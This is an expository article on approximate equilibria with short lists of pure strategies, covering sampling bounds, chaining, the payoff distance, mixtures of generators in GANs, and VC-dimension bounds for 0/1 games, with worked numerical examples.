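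Shortening MAX's strategy by the same method requires a payoff that is Lipschitz in x and a net in MIN's set. When both conditions hold, the two lists together form an approximate equilibrium.

*Lipschitz Continuity and Approximate Equilibria* (2015) uses Lipschitz continuity differently, in games with several players. Each strategy is a weighted average of a given list of vectors. Drawing k of these vectors according to the weights and averaging them gives a nearby strategy, which has a similar payoff by the Lipschitz condition. The number k depends on the number of players, the Lipschitz constant and the size of the vectors. These games may have no exact equilibrium, in which case the algorithm either finds an approximate one or reports that no exact one exists.

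### Counting points in a ball

The theorem is useful because covering numbers grow quickly but their logarithms do not. Let Y be a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, and let r be at most 1. Choose points in Y one at a time, each more than r from all the earlier ones, until no more can be added. These points form a net of radius r, since any strategy in Y farther than r from all of them could have been added.

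To bound their number, put a small ball of radius r/2 around each point. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. In p dimensions volume is proportional to the p-th power of the radius, so the number of points times (r/2)^p is at most (1 + r/2)^p. Hence

N(r) ≤ (1 + 2/r)^p ≤ (3/r)^p.

Comparing volumes also shows that covering the unit ball takes at least (1/r)^p balls of radius r, so ln N(r) lies between p·ln(1/r) and p·ln(3/r).

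If we split the allowed error ε evenly, with ε₁ = ε/2 and r = ε/(2L), the theorem requires k > 2p·ln(6L/ε)/ε². This bound grows linearly with the dimension p but only logarithmically with the Lipschitz constant L.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, obtain a bound of this form when the strategies are neural networks with p parameters. The logarithm matters there because, as they note, a network's Lipschitz constants can be exponential in its number of layers, and the logarithm of such a constant is only proportional to the number of layers.

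### An example in ten dimensions

Suppose MAX picks a point of the cube [0,1]^10 and the payoff is 1-Lipschitz in that point, in the maximum norm. MIN will accept a total error of 0.1, of which we allot ε₁ = 0.09 to sampling and r = 0.01 to the net. Along each axis, 50 points cover the interval, so N(r) = 50^10, nearly 10^17. The natural logarithm of N(r) is about 39.12, and dividing it by 2ε₁² = 0.0162 gives about 2,414.8, so 2,415 pure strategies are enough.

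The net is used only in the proof, so nobody has to write it down. A player with an optimal mixture draws 2,700 times from it, and the resulting list is good with probability at least 99%. But checking a particular list requires finding MAX's best reply in the whole cube, which can be a hard optimisation problem.

Splitting the error evenly, with 0.05 for each part, would require 4,606 strategies, while the best possible split would save only six compared with 2,415. Uniform convergence would raise the count from 2,415 to 2,886, because its two Lipschitz steps require a radius of 0.005 and it bounds errors in both directions.

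If the payoff is a thousand times steeper, with L = 1,000, the radius must fall to 0.00001 and each axis needs 50,000 points. The list grows only to 6,679 strategies, since each tenfold increase in L adds about 1,421. Reducing the error lengthens the list much more. With L = 1 again and a total error of 0.01, divided in the same proportions, MIN needs 383,618 strategies.

### Sampling or a grid

Wald's method of moving probability onto a few points is an alternative to sampling. Suppose MIN also chooses from [0,1]^d and the payoff is 1-Lipschitz in x. Rounding every point in MIN's optimal mixture to the nearest point of the grid with coordinates 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 moves it by at most 0.1, which changes the payoff by at most 0.1. The rounded mixture is therefore 0.1-optimal, and its support has at most 5^d points, compared with about 242d for sampling.

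| Dimension d | Grid points, 5^d | Sampled strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 242 |
| 2 | 25 | 483 |
| 3 | 125 | 725 |
| 4 | 625 | 966 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,208 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 2,415 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 4,830 |

The grid is better in up to four dimensions, and sampling is better in five or more. However, rounding requires smoothness in MIN's own strategy and assumes nothing about MAX's set, while sampling requires smoothness and a net on MAX's side. The rounded mixture also has unequal probabilities, so it isn't k-uniform.

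A second argument gives a bound of 5^d pure strategies for MIN without any smoothness in x. If MAX may play only the 5^d grid points of its own cube, MIN needs no more pure strategies than MAX has. This is a fact about finite games, and Wald extends it to an infinite strategy set for MIN, up to an arbitrarily small error. By the Lipschitz step, the resulting mixture loses at most 0.1 more against the rest of MAX's cube. So in low dimensions MIN can have a mixture of few pure strategies even if the payoff jumps with every change of x.

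*Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies* (Takahashi, 1962) applies the rounding method to stochastic games, in which the players move among several positions, play a separate game at each, and influence where they go next through their choices. The paper assumes that play stops with probability at least p₀ at every step, so play lasts at most 1/p₀ steps on average. If moving probability onto finitely many points lowers a player's payoff by at most ε′ in each one-step game, the values of the whole game therefore change by at most ε′/p₀.

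In some games a grid is close to the best that MIN can do. One example is Kuhn's game in d dimensions, with MAX restricted to functions with slope at most 1 in the maximum norm. MIN picks a point of [0,1]^d, MAX picks a function φ with values in [0,1] and average 1/2, and V is again 1/2. MAX's set now has finite nets of every radius, and MIN can come within 0.1 of V by rounding the uniform distribution to a grid of 5^d points.

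Suppose MIN uses only k points, with any probabilities. MAX can choose a function that takes its largest value at all k points, falls with slope 1 until the distance to the nearest point reaches t = 1/(2k^(1/d)), and is constant beyond that. At most a fraction k(2s)^d of the cube lies within distance s of the k points, and integrating the remaining fraction over s from 0 to t shows that the function's average is at least t·d/(d+1) below its largest value. Since its average is 1/2, its value at the k points is at least 1/2 + t·d/(d+1).

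For MIN to be within 0.1 of the value, k must therefore be at least (5d/(d+1))^d, which is about 3.77 million points in ten dimensions. This bound is never less than 5^d/e, and sampling cannot beat it. The theorem is consistent with this, because the logarithm of the covering number of the functions MAX can choose itself grows exponentially with d.

### Chaining over many scales

Chaining uses the fact that neighbouring points of a fine net have similar payoffs, whereas the net theorem treats all the points as unrelated. When L = 1, for example, two points 0.02 apart have payoffs within 0.02 of each other, so a list can't do very well against one and very badly against the other.

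Let Z(y) be the sampling error at y, which is the list's average payoff against y minus u(p,y). We cut the cube [0,1]^d into 2^d smaller cubes, cut each of those in the same way, and so on. A chain of steps leads from the centre of [0,1]^d to any y, with each step going from the centre of a cube to the centre of the smaller cube that contains y. So Z(y) equals Z at the centre of [0,1]^d plus the changes in Z along the chain.

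The estimate behind Hoeffding's inequality also bounds an expected maximum. Suppose there are N averages, each of k independent terms with expectation zero, and the terms of each average lie in an interval of length R. The expected value of the largest average is then at most R·√(ln N/(2k)). When L = 1, step j moves each coordinate by 2^(−j−1), so the terms in the change lie in an interval of length 2^(−j). There are 2^(jd) possible endpoints. The expected largest change at step j is thus at most

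2^(−j)·√(j·d·ln 2/(2k)).

The logarithm of the number of endpoints grows in proportion to j, while the length of the interval halves at each step, so the sum over all steps converges to 1.347·√(d·ln 2/(2k)). Since Z at the centre has expectation zero, this sum also bounds the expected largest error over the whole cube, and some list has a largest error no greater than that expectation. MIN therefore has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy whenever k is at least 0.63d/ε², with no log(1/ε) factor.

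In the ten-dimensional example with L = 1, chaining reduces the number of sampled strategies from 2,415 to 630 at ε = 0.1, and from about 51 million to 6.3 million at ε = 0.001. It also lowers the dimension at which sampling needs fewer strategies than the grid. At ε = 0.1, sampling with chaining needs about 63d strategies, which is 252 in four dimensions, compared with 625 for the grid. The grid now needs fewer strategies only in three dimensions or below.

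Chaining helps less when payoffs are steep. With L = 1,000, points more than about 0.001 apart can have completely different payoffs, so the early steps of the chain are useless. The chain has to start from a fine grid, and the union bound applies in full to the points of that grid. Starting from 20,000 points per axis, the calculation gives 5,495 strategies instead of 6,679. For a ball or cube in p dimensions and L at least 1, the number of strategies is of order p·(1 + log L)/ε².

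The remaining log L cannot be removed in general, because a game with a large Lipschitz constant can contain a large finite game. Place points in [0,1]^d at a spacing of 2/L and assign them the payoffs of any finite game with one MAX reply per point. Around each point, let the payoff fall with slope L until it reaches zero. The resulting payoff is L-Lipschitz, and MAX never gains by leaving the chosen points. With L = 1,000 and d = 10, MIN faces a finite game with 501^10 replies. Althöfer's result that the logarithm in the finite theorem is necessary then applies, and the logarithm of the number of replies is about d·ln(L/2).

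### Measuring distance by payoffs

The constants L and N(r) both depend on how one measures distance in Y. If the strategies are lengths, changing from metres to millimetres divides L by 1,000 and leaves the game as it was. It is more natural to let the game define the distance:

d(y,y′) = sup over x of |u(x,y) − u(x,y′)|.

This is the largest difference between the two replies' payoffs over all of MIN's choices, or the least upper bound if there is no largest. Wald calls it the intrinsic distance and builds the theory of infinite games on it. In a footnote he credits Eduard Helly with a similar "polar distance function" for linear spaces, and some game theorists call it the Helly metric. Two replies at distance zero have the same payoff against every choice of MIN's, so they count as one strategy.

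With this distance every payoff is 1-Lipschitz in y, which simplifies the theorem. If k is greater than ln N(r)/(2ε₁²), with N(r) counted in the payoff distance, some k-uniform strategy guarantees at most V + ε₁ + r. The result is no weaker than before, because if u is L-Lipschitz in some other distance, a net of radius r in that distance is a net of radius at most Lr in the payoff distance.

Measuring distance by payoffs often reduces the number of strategies needed. Suppose MAX picks ten numbers in [0,1] but the payoff depends only on their average, with slope 1. In the maximum norm, the covering number at radius 0.01 is 50^10. In the payoff distance it is at most 50, because strategies with the same average coincide, and MIN needs 242 strategies instead of 2,415. The sample size depends on the dimension of the payoffs, which can be much lower than the dimension of the strategies.

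Wald proves that if one player's strategy set has a finite net of every radius in the payoff distance, then so does the other player's, and the game has a value. This condition replaces compactness and continuity, and it involves only the payoffs. The game in which the larger number wins fails the condition, because any two distinct numbers are at distance 1.

One player's net can be exponentially larger than the other's. Up to a small error, a strategy x of MIN matters only through its payoffs against the N(r) points of a net in MAX's set. Rounding each of those payoffs to one of m levels divides MIN's strategies into at most m^N(r) groups whose members are nearly interchangeable. The logarithm of MIN's covering number can therefore be as large as N(r)·ln(m), while MAX's is only ln N(r). In such a game the sampling bound gives MIN a short list of strategies to mix over, but for MAX it is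 no better than placing probability on the net itself. Kuhn's game with limited slopes is an example with the players exchanged.

*Nearly Compact and Continuous Games* shows that the games satisfying Wald's condition are exactly those obtained from compact, continuous games by restricting players to dense subsets of their strategy sets, such as the rational numbers in [0,1]. With the payoff distance, the theorem therefore does not depend on how strategies are described, but it still does not cover essentially discontinuous games.

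Nets can fail when the payoff is discontinuous. Suppose MIN picks x and MAX picks y, both in [0,1], and the payoff to MAX is 1 if y > x and 0 otherwise. For any two replies y < y′, the choice x = y gives payoff 0 against y and 1 against y′. Any two distinct replies are therefore at distance 1 from each other, and no finite net has a radius below 1. Yet a short list sampled from any mixture of MIN's can approximate its payoffs against every y, because the expected payoff against y is the probability that x < y. Proving this requires a different way of counting MAX's replies.

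## Mixtures of generators in generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that learn by competing, usually to produce artificial images. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is trained to return high numbers for real images and low numbers for generated ones. The generator is trained to raise the discriminator's number on generated images, so the two networks play a zero-sum game.

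In the terms of a zero-sum game, MIN chooses a generator G and MAX chooses a discriminator D. A pure strategy is a full setting of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Arora and colleagues use the payoff

F(G,D) = E[φ(D(z))] + E[φ(1 − D(G(h)))],

where z is a random real image, h is random Gaussian noise, G(h) is the generated image, and φ is an increasing concave function. The first term is large when D returns high numbers for real images, and the second is large when it returns low numbers for generated ones. Goodfellow's original GAN has φ(t) = log t, and the later Wasserstein GAN has φ(t) = t.

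This game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the real data are three equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle. Each of MIN's generators produces only one point. Each of MAX's discriminators has a narrow peak of height 1 somewhere on the circle and is almost 0 far from it. Let φ(t) = t. Whatever point MIN chooses, MAX can put the peak on a real point at least a third of the circle away and get a payoff of about 4/3. Wherever MAX puts the peak, MIN can produce the point under it and hold the payoff to about 1/3. So for any pair of pure strategies, at least one player gains by switching.

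The gap disappears when both players can use mixed strategies. If MIN picks one of the three real points at random, the generated data have the same distribution as the real data, and the payoff is 1 whatever MAX does. MAX can also guarantee 1 by placing the peak uniformly at random on the circle.

MIN plays a mixed strategy by drawing a generator at random and running it on random noise. The payoff depends on the generator only through an average over generated images, so a mixture of generators has the same payoff as a single source that produces their images in the same proportions. For discriminators, φ is concave but need not be linear, so a single discriminator that returns the average of several discriminators' outputs does at least as well for MAX as a random choice among them, and may do better.

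### A finite mixture that wins

Arora and colleagues prove that MIN needs only finitely many generators to come within ε of the value, whatever the real images look like. Their bound on the number of generators uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | number of parameters in a discriminator |
| L | the most that a discriminator's output on any image can change per unit change in its parameters |
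| L′ | the most that its output can change per unit change in the image |
| L_φ | Lipschitz constant of φ |
| Δ | bound on φ, whose values lie between −Δ and Δ |
| ε | allowed error |

The discriminators' parameters lie in a p-dimensional ball of radius 1. MAX can play a discriminator that returns 1/2 for every image. MIN's generators can approximate any single point, which means that for every image z and every ζ > 0, some generator's output is within ζ of z on average. This condition is mild because a network can meet it by producing the same image whatever its noise input.

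Under these assumptions, the uniform mixture over some list of k generators forms an ε-approximate equilibrium with the discriminator that always returns 1/2, where k is of order Δ²·p·log(LL′L_φ·p/ε)/ε². In the terms used above, MIN has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy.

The value of this game is V = 2φ(1/2). MAX can guarantee this payoff by always answering 1/2, because both terms are then φ(1/2) whatever MIN does. MIN can keep the payoff to at most 2φ(1/2) + L_φL′ζ by drawing a random real image z and playing a generator whose output is within ζ of z. If the generated images had exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the payoff would be the average of φ(D(z)) + φ(1 − D(z)) over real images, which is at most 2φ(1/2) because φ is concave. The small difference between the two distributions changes the payoff by at most L_φL′ζ, and MIN can make ζ as small as desired. For the Wasserstein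 GAN, V = 1.

The rest is the net-and-sampling argument of the previous section, with a list of k generators drawn from MIN's near-optimal mixture and a net over the discriminator's parameters. For a fixed discriminator, only the second term of the payoff varies with the generator, and its values lie in an interval of length 2Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average payoff of the list exceeds its expectation by ε/2 or more with probability at most e^(−kε²/(8Δ²)). Moving the discriminator's parameters by r changes each of the two terms by at most LL_φr, so a net of radius ε/(4LL_φ) costs another ε/2. Such a net needs at most (12LL_φ/ε)^p points, so a good list exists whenever

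k > 8Δ²·p·ln(12LL_φ/ε)/ε².

For a Wasserstein GAN whose discriminator has a million parameters, with L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.3 billion generators, far too many to train in practice. Here Δ = 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from φ only shifts the payoff by a constant.

It is also larger than most training sets. In practice, the payoff is an average over the training images, so MIN can match the real data by producing every training image equally often. For a set of 200,000 images, a mixture of 200,000 generators matches the data against any discriminator. The theorem improves on copying the training images only if there are more distinct real images than the k in the formula.

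### Slips in the printed proof

The constants above differ from the published ones because the proof by Arora and colleagues contains several small errors. The theorem still holds, and correcting one of the errors makes the result easier to interpret.

The proof starts from a pair of optimal mixed strategies and cites von Neumann's theorem for their existence, but that theorem covers only finite strategy sets. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, fixes this by assuming compact parameter sets and using Glicksberg's theorem instead.

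Neither theorem is necessary, however, because calculating the value already gives MAX an optimal strategy and MIN a strategy as close to optimal as desired. MIN can sample generators directly from its strategy. These generators are as simple as possible, since each produces a close approximation of a single randomly chosen real image.

The other slips affect only the constants:

- The bound on the size of the net contains an n where the number of parameters p belongs. Barnett's version repeats this.
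- The printed exponent in the Hoeffding step is ε²k/(2Δ²), where ε²k/(8Δ²) is correct. The corrected proof needs four times as many generators, which the unspecified constant in the theorem absorbs.
- The net's radius includes the factor L′, although the net lies in the space of discriminator parameters, where only L and L_φ matter. L′ enters the calculation of the value, but its contribution vanishes as ζ goes to 0. The theorem's bound therefore doesn't need L′ at all, and if L′ is below 1, the printed net is too coarse for the claimed error.

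The assumption that φ is bounded matters more, because the logarithm in the original GAN goes to minus infinity as its argument goes to 0. The theorem therefore applies only with a modified φ, such as φ(t) = log(δ + (1 − δ)t), whose values lie between log δ and 0. With δ = 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, the number of generators given by the formula rises from 2.3 billion to about 69 billion, mainly because the payoff has a wider range.

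### Folding the mixture into one network

A GAN normally has a single generator, so a mixture is an awkward solution. A second theorem by Arora and colleagues replaces the mixture with one larger network, which gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. The construction works for networks whose last layer consists of rectified linear units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

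The large network contains all k generators and has one extra noise input, h₀, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The real line is divided into k intervals that h₀ hits with equal probability. A small two-layer network, the selector, computes k numbers s₁, …, s_k from h₀, where s_i is 1 if h₀ lies in the i-th interval and 0 otherwise. Each output unit of the i-th generator receives an extra input equal to a large negative number times 1 − s_i. If s_i = 1, this extra input is zero and the generator works as before. If s_i = 0, it makes the total input to every output unit negative, so the generator returns 0. A final layer adds the k outputs, so the large network returns the output of the selected generator.

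The selector can't jump from 0 to 1, because a network of this type computes a continuous function. Instead, it rises along a short ramp at each boundary between intervals, and while h₀ is on a ramp, the network blends two generators. The construction makes the ramps so short that h₀ lands on one with probability at most δ, which changes the payoff by at most 2Δδ. (The printed formula for the ramps gives −1 instead of 1 because its two terms are subtracted in the wrong order.) Setting δ = ε/(4Δ) and starting from an ε/2-optimal mixture keeps the total error at most ε.

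If each generator has p parameters, as the discriminator does, the large network has about k·p parameters, which is of order p² up to the logarithm and the factor Δ²/ε². In the earlier example this is 2.3 quadrillion. Most of these parameters are unnecessary, because each component only has to reproduce one image. A table of 2.3 billion colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 numbers per image, could replace the network and would hold about 7 trillion numbers.

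The proof compares the large generator only with the original discriminators, which have p parameters. If MAX could also use discriminators with k·p parameters, the bound would require a mixture of correspondingly more generators. Arora and colleagues first published the result for the Wasserstein payoff alone and later extended it to other choices of φ. They leave open whether pure equilibria exist for the highly structured networks used in practice, which contain no selector.

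### What a winning generator proves

MIN wins the game when no discriminator can push the payoff noticeably above 2φ(1/2). If MAX could use any function as a discriminator, a win would mean that the generated distribution is essentially the real one. In practice, discriminators have limited size, so Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance between two distributions as the largest amount by which any discriminator in a given class can raise the payoff above 2φ(1/2) when one distribution supplies the real images and the other the generated ones. For φ(t) = t, this distance is the largest difference between a discriminator's average outputs on the two distributions.

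If m is at least a constant times p·Δ²·log(LL_φ·p/ε)/ε², then with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), the neural net distance between two distributions is within ε of the distance between samples of m images from each. So a generator that wins on the training images also nearly wins on the full distribution of real images. The proof relies on the uniform convergence described in the previous section.

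The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which researchers had used to interpret GAN training, lack this property. Arora and colleagues compare a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that its points typically have length about 1, with a sample of m points from it. For large d, the Wasserstein distance between the two is at least 1.1 unless m is exponentially large in d. The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals log 2, its largest possible value, for every finite m.

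The same property also implies that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish the real distribution from a random sample of about p/ε² of its images, up to logarithmic factors. A generator that produces only those images wins the game to within ε, even if the real distribution contains far more. Giving the discriminator more training images does not help, because the limit comes from its size. The generator constructed in the theorem about finite mixtures is of this kind, because its k components are k sampled images.

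In Kuhn's game, MAX can defeat any finite list of strategies, but a discriminator with p parameters has too few essentially different settings to defeat a long list of images.

The result shows only that winning the game does not prove diversity, not that trained GANs lack it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, restates the argument with the same net, sampling step and selector. Zhao notes that a small neural net distance can mean either that the two distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to separate them.

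*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures that weakness separately. It bounds a GAN's error against a richer benchmark class of functions, and one term in the bound is the discriminators' error in approximating that class. Large discriminators can make this term small, but a rich benchmark class has a large covering number. For functions on a d-dimensional cube with smoothness β (roughly the number of derivatives they have), the logarithm of the covering number grows like r^(−d/β) as the radius r shrinks, and d is in the thousands for images.

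Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), proposed a test of a generator's diversity based on the birthday paradox. About √N draws from N equally likely images have a good chance of including a duplicate. So if samples of s generated images often contain near-identical pairs, the generator probably produces only about s² distinct images. The estimate can be too low if a few images are very common, but that imbalance would also be a failure of training.

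*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that, on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, a batch of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the GAN could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. The result was the same for an ordinary GAN and for one with a mixture of generators.

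### Five generators in practice

That mixture came from MIX+GAN, a training method that Arora and colleagues proposed based on their theorem. It trains T generators and T discriminators with the same architecture but separate parameters. Each network has a weight, the probability of choosing it, and training adjusts the weights along with the parameters to optimise the weighted average of F over all T² pairs. Some weights tended to shrink towards zero during training, so the method adds a penalty that keeps them closer to uniform. GPU memory limited T to five.

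They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten categories. They evaluated the generated images with the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each image to one category and the categories vary from image to image. The base models were DCGAN, which uses convolutional networks, and the Wasserstein GAN.

| Model | Generators | Discriminators | Inception Score |
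|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, best variant | 1 | 1 | 7.16 |
| DCGAN, five times the size | 1 | 1 | 7.34 |
| MIX+DCGAN | 5 | 5 | 7.72 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 1 | 1 | 3.82 |
| MIX+Wasserstein GAN | 5 | 5 | 4.04 |
| Real images | – | – | 11.24 |

A mixture of five has five times as many parameters as a single pair, so the comparison with the larger DCGAN is the most informative. Arora and colleagues tuned the larger network over 27 settings, and it achieved only about a third of the mixture's gain, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Other single-generator designs still did better at the time, and the best scored 8.59.

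These experiments provide little evidence about the theorem. With five generators and a million discriminator parameters, the theorem's error bound exceeds the entire range of the payoff, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The method also mixes discriminators and learns unequal weights, while the theorem uses a single constant discriminator and a uniform mixture. Each generator in the theorem produces a single image, whereas each trained generator produces many. Even if a good mixture exists, training may not find it. The section on computing mixtures covers this problem.

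### A bound that grows as 1/ε

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg GAN*, reduced the dependence on the error from 1/ε² to 1/ε under a stronger assumption. Their GAN has k generators with equal weights and one discriminator with p parameters. Suppose the payoff is a concave function of those parameters. Then MIN has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy whenever

k > (p + 1)·B/ε,

where B measures how far the generators' side of the game is from being convex. If a generator's payoff is convex in its parameters, B is 0. With a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, this is about ten million generators, compared with 2.3 billion from the sampling bound.

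The proof uses the Shapley–Folkman lemma. The sum of k sets in m dimensions is the set of all sums of one point from each set. By the lemma, every point in the convex hull of this sum can be written as a sum of k points, one from each set or its convex hull, with at most m of them from the convex hulls. In the GAN, each generator supplies one set in p + 1 dimensions, so at most p + 1 generators contribute an error, each of size at most B. Averaging over k generators leaves a total error of at most (p + 1)·B/k.

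A more direct argument gives the same rate. If the payoff is concave in MAX's p parameters, which range over a compact convex set, Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets implies that MIN can come arbitrarily close to the value with a mixture of at most p + 1 generators. Their probabilities are generally unequal, and rounding them to multiples of 1/k changes the expected payoff by at most about (p + 1)/k of the payoff range. The sampling bound does not use this structure, because it allows MAX's replies to be nearly arbitrary.

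The assumption holds for simple discriminators such as logistic regression, but not for neural networks with several layers, whose payoff is not concave in their parameters. For those, the theorem adds an error term that measures the lack of concavity and does not shrink as the number of generators grows. So the 1/ε bound does not replace the bound of Arora and colleagues for the networks used in practice.

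Zhang and colleagues also claim an ε-approximate equilibrium for general networks with the same number of generators. However, their proof uses the theorem's assumption to mean that a single generator can come arbitrarily close to the distribution of real images. Such a generator wins the game by itself, so the theorem gives no information about mixtures. Two of the theorem's inequalities are also printed the wrong way round.

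Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. On data from eight clusters in the plane, one large generator performed poorly, while eight small ones covered all the clusters, and each tended to learn a similar share. On CIFAR-10 without category labels, ten generators reached an Inception Score of 7.62, compared with 7.52 for MGAN, an earlier multi-generator design with about as many parameters. MIX+DCGAN's score of 7.72 is not comparable, because that model trained with labels. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of real and generated images and is better when lower, the ten generators scored 26.76 and MGAN scored 31.34. Ten generators worked better than 5 or 20, so the results did not keep improving with more generators, as the theory might suggest they would.

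### Mixtures of generators since 2018

Researchers adopted multi-generator training mainly to remedy mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Padala and Gujar's 2018 survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, lists mixtures of generators or discriminators among the remedies, alongside changes to the loss function and the optimiser. *A New Paradigm for Generative Adversarial Networks based on Randomized Decision Rules* (2023) returns to the game-theoretic idea by training one discriminator against a probability distribution over generators. It notes that a single "super generator" can represent the mixture, much as the selector does.

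Mode collapse remains a central problem for GANs in 2026, but mixtures of generators no longer seem to be a leading remedy. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) instead lists training stabilisers and regularisers, data augmentation, and hybrids with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) also uses a regulariser, to address a subtler form of the problem in which the generator covers every mode but produces little variety within each.

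Some specialised work still divides up the data. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025), a model that generates records of appliances' electricity use, sorts the data into clusters before generating. On average it reproduced 61% of the operating patterns in the measured data, compared with 51% for the best of the other GANs tested and 3% for the worst.

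## Discontinuous payoffs: VC dimension in place of a net

The bound on the number of generators relies on a net over the discriminators' parameters, and a net helps only if nearby replies have similar payoffs. This condition fails in the game where MAX wins by picking the larger number in [0,1], because any two distinct replies are at distance 1 in the payoff distance. In the threshold game, MAX also wins ties, so the payoff is 1 if x is at most y, and 0 otherwise.

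Nets fail in the same way in any game whose payoffs are all 0 or 1 if the replies have infinitely many distinct payoff functions. Two replies with different payoff functions have payoffs that differ by 1 against some x, so a net of radius below 1 needs a separate point for each payoff function, and the sum in the union bound is again infinite.

Sampling still works for threshold payoffs. Against the reply y, the expected payoff of a mixed strategy p is the probability that x ≤ y, which is the cumulative distribution function of p at y. The expected payoff of choosing uniformly from a list of k numbers is the fraction of its entries that are at most y. If the k numbers are independent draws from p, the probability that these two payoffs differ by more than ε for at least one y is at most 2e^(−2kε²). This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, given in its sharp form in *Statistical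 Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025).

For ε = 0.1, the bound 2e^(−2kε²) is below 1 once k reaches 35. So for every p, some list of 35 numbers matches it to within 0.1 against all thresholds at once, and 265 draws give such a list with probability at least 99%. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions, gives the same bound for one fixed y, so covering infinitely many thresholds requires no more samples than Hoeffding's inequality requires for one. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) also derives tighter bounds for stretches of the line where the distribution function stays close to 0 or 1.

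A player who knows p can do better by choosing the numbers than by drawing them at random. The 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of p, played with equal probability, match p to within 0.1 against every threshold.

The threshold game is trivial, since MAX always wins by playing y = 1. In a less trivial game, MIN hides at a point on a circle and MAX searches an arc covering a tenth of it, with payoff 1 if the arc contains the point. Each player can guarantee 1/10 by choosing a position uniformly at random, so V = 0.1. Any two different arcs are again at distance 1. If we cut the circle open at one point, the probability that MIN's point lies in a given arc is the difference between two values of the distribution function, or 1 minus such a difference. If each value is off by at most 0.05, the probability is off by at most 0.1, so 139 samples are enough to approximate any mixed strategy of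 MIN's to within 0.1 against every arc.

### Counting behaviours instead of replies

MIN's k sampled numbers cut the line into at most k + 1 pieces, and all thresholds within a piece have the same payoffs against the sample. The infinitely many thresholds therefore produce at most k + 1 of the 2^k possible patterns of 0s and 1s.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how many patterns a family of yes/no functions can produce. The family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the family gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

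Thresholds shatter the single point 0.5, because y = 0.7 labels it yes and y = 0.3 labels it no. They shatter no pair x₁ < x₂, because every threshold that labels x₂ yes also labels x₁ yes, so their VC dimension is 1. The arcs in the hiding game have VC dimension 2. They shatter two points that are close together but no three points, because if one arc covers all three, every arc that covers the outer two also covers the middle one.

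By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family of VC dimension d produces at most (n + 1)^d patterns on n points. For d = 2 and n = 100, that is at most 10,201 of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns. A union bound over these patterns works because their number grows at most as a power of n, while the chance of a large sampling error falls exponentially in n.

One difficulty remains. The union bound needs a list of events fixed before the draw, and the patterns depend on the sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this with a second, imaginary sample:

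1. Suppose the list pays more than ε above u(p,y) against some reply y. Draw a second list of k strategies from p. If k is at least 2/ε², then with probability at least 1/2 the second list pays at most u(p,y) + ε/2 against that y, so the two lists differ by more than ε/2.
2. Now fix all 2k draws and toss a coin for each position to decide which of its two draws goes into which list. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the points are fixed before the randomness enters, and MAX's replies produce at most (2k + 1)^d patterns on them.
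3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the lists differ by more than ε/2 on any one pattern is at most e^(−kε²/8). So the original list fails with probability at most 2(2k + 1)^d·e^(−kε²/8).

For thresholds and ε = 0.1, this chance drops below 1 only at k = 8,332, so the general argument is much looser than the inequality specific to thresholds. It gives a list length of order d·ln(1/ε)/ε², and later work removed the logarithm by chaining, as in the Lipschitz case. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) state the resulting theorem in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. For any probability distribution and any family of VC dimension d, there is a list of O(d/ε²) points, repeats allowed, on which every function in the family has an average within ε of its average under the distribution.

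### Short lists in 0/1 games

Write the payoffs of a finite 0/1 game as a table, with a row for each of MIN's pure strategies x and a column for each of MAX's pure strategies y. Let d be the VC dimension of the rows as functions of y. The dual VC dimension d* is the VC dimension of the columns as functions of x. Moran and Yehudayoff show that for every ε, MIN has an ε-optimal k-uniform strategy with k = O(d*/ε²), and MAX has one with k = O(d/ε²). Neither bound includes the logarithm of the number of strategies.

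The length of MIN's list depends on the dimension of the columns because the list has to do well against every column. The proof applies the approximation theorem to MIN's optimal mixture, with the columns as the family of functions. Likewise, in the finite theorem the length of MIN's list depends on the number of MAX's strategies.

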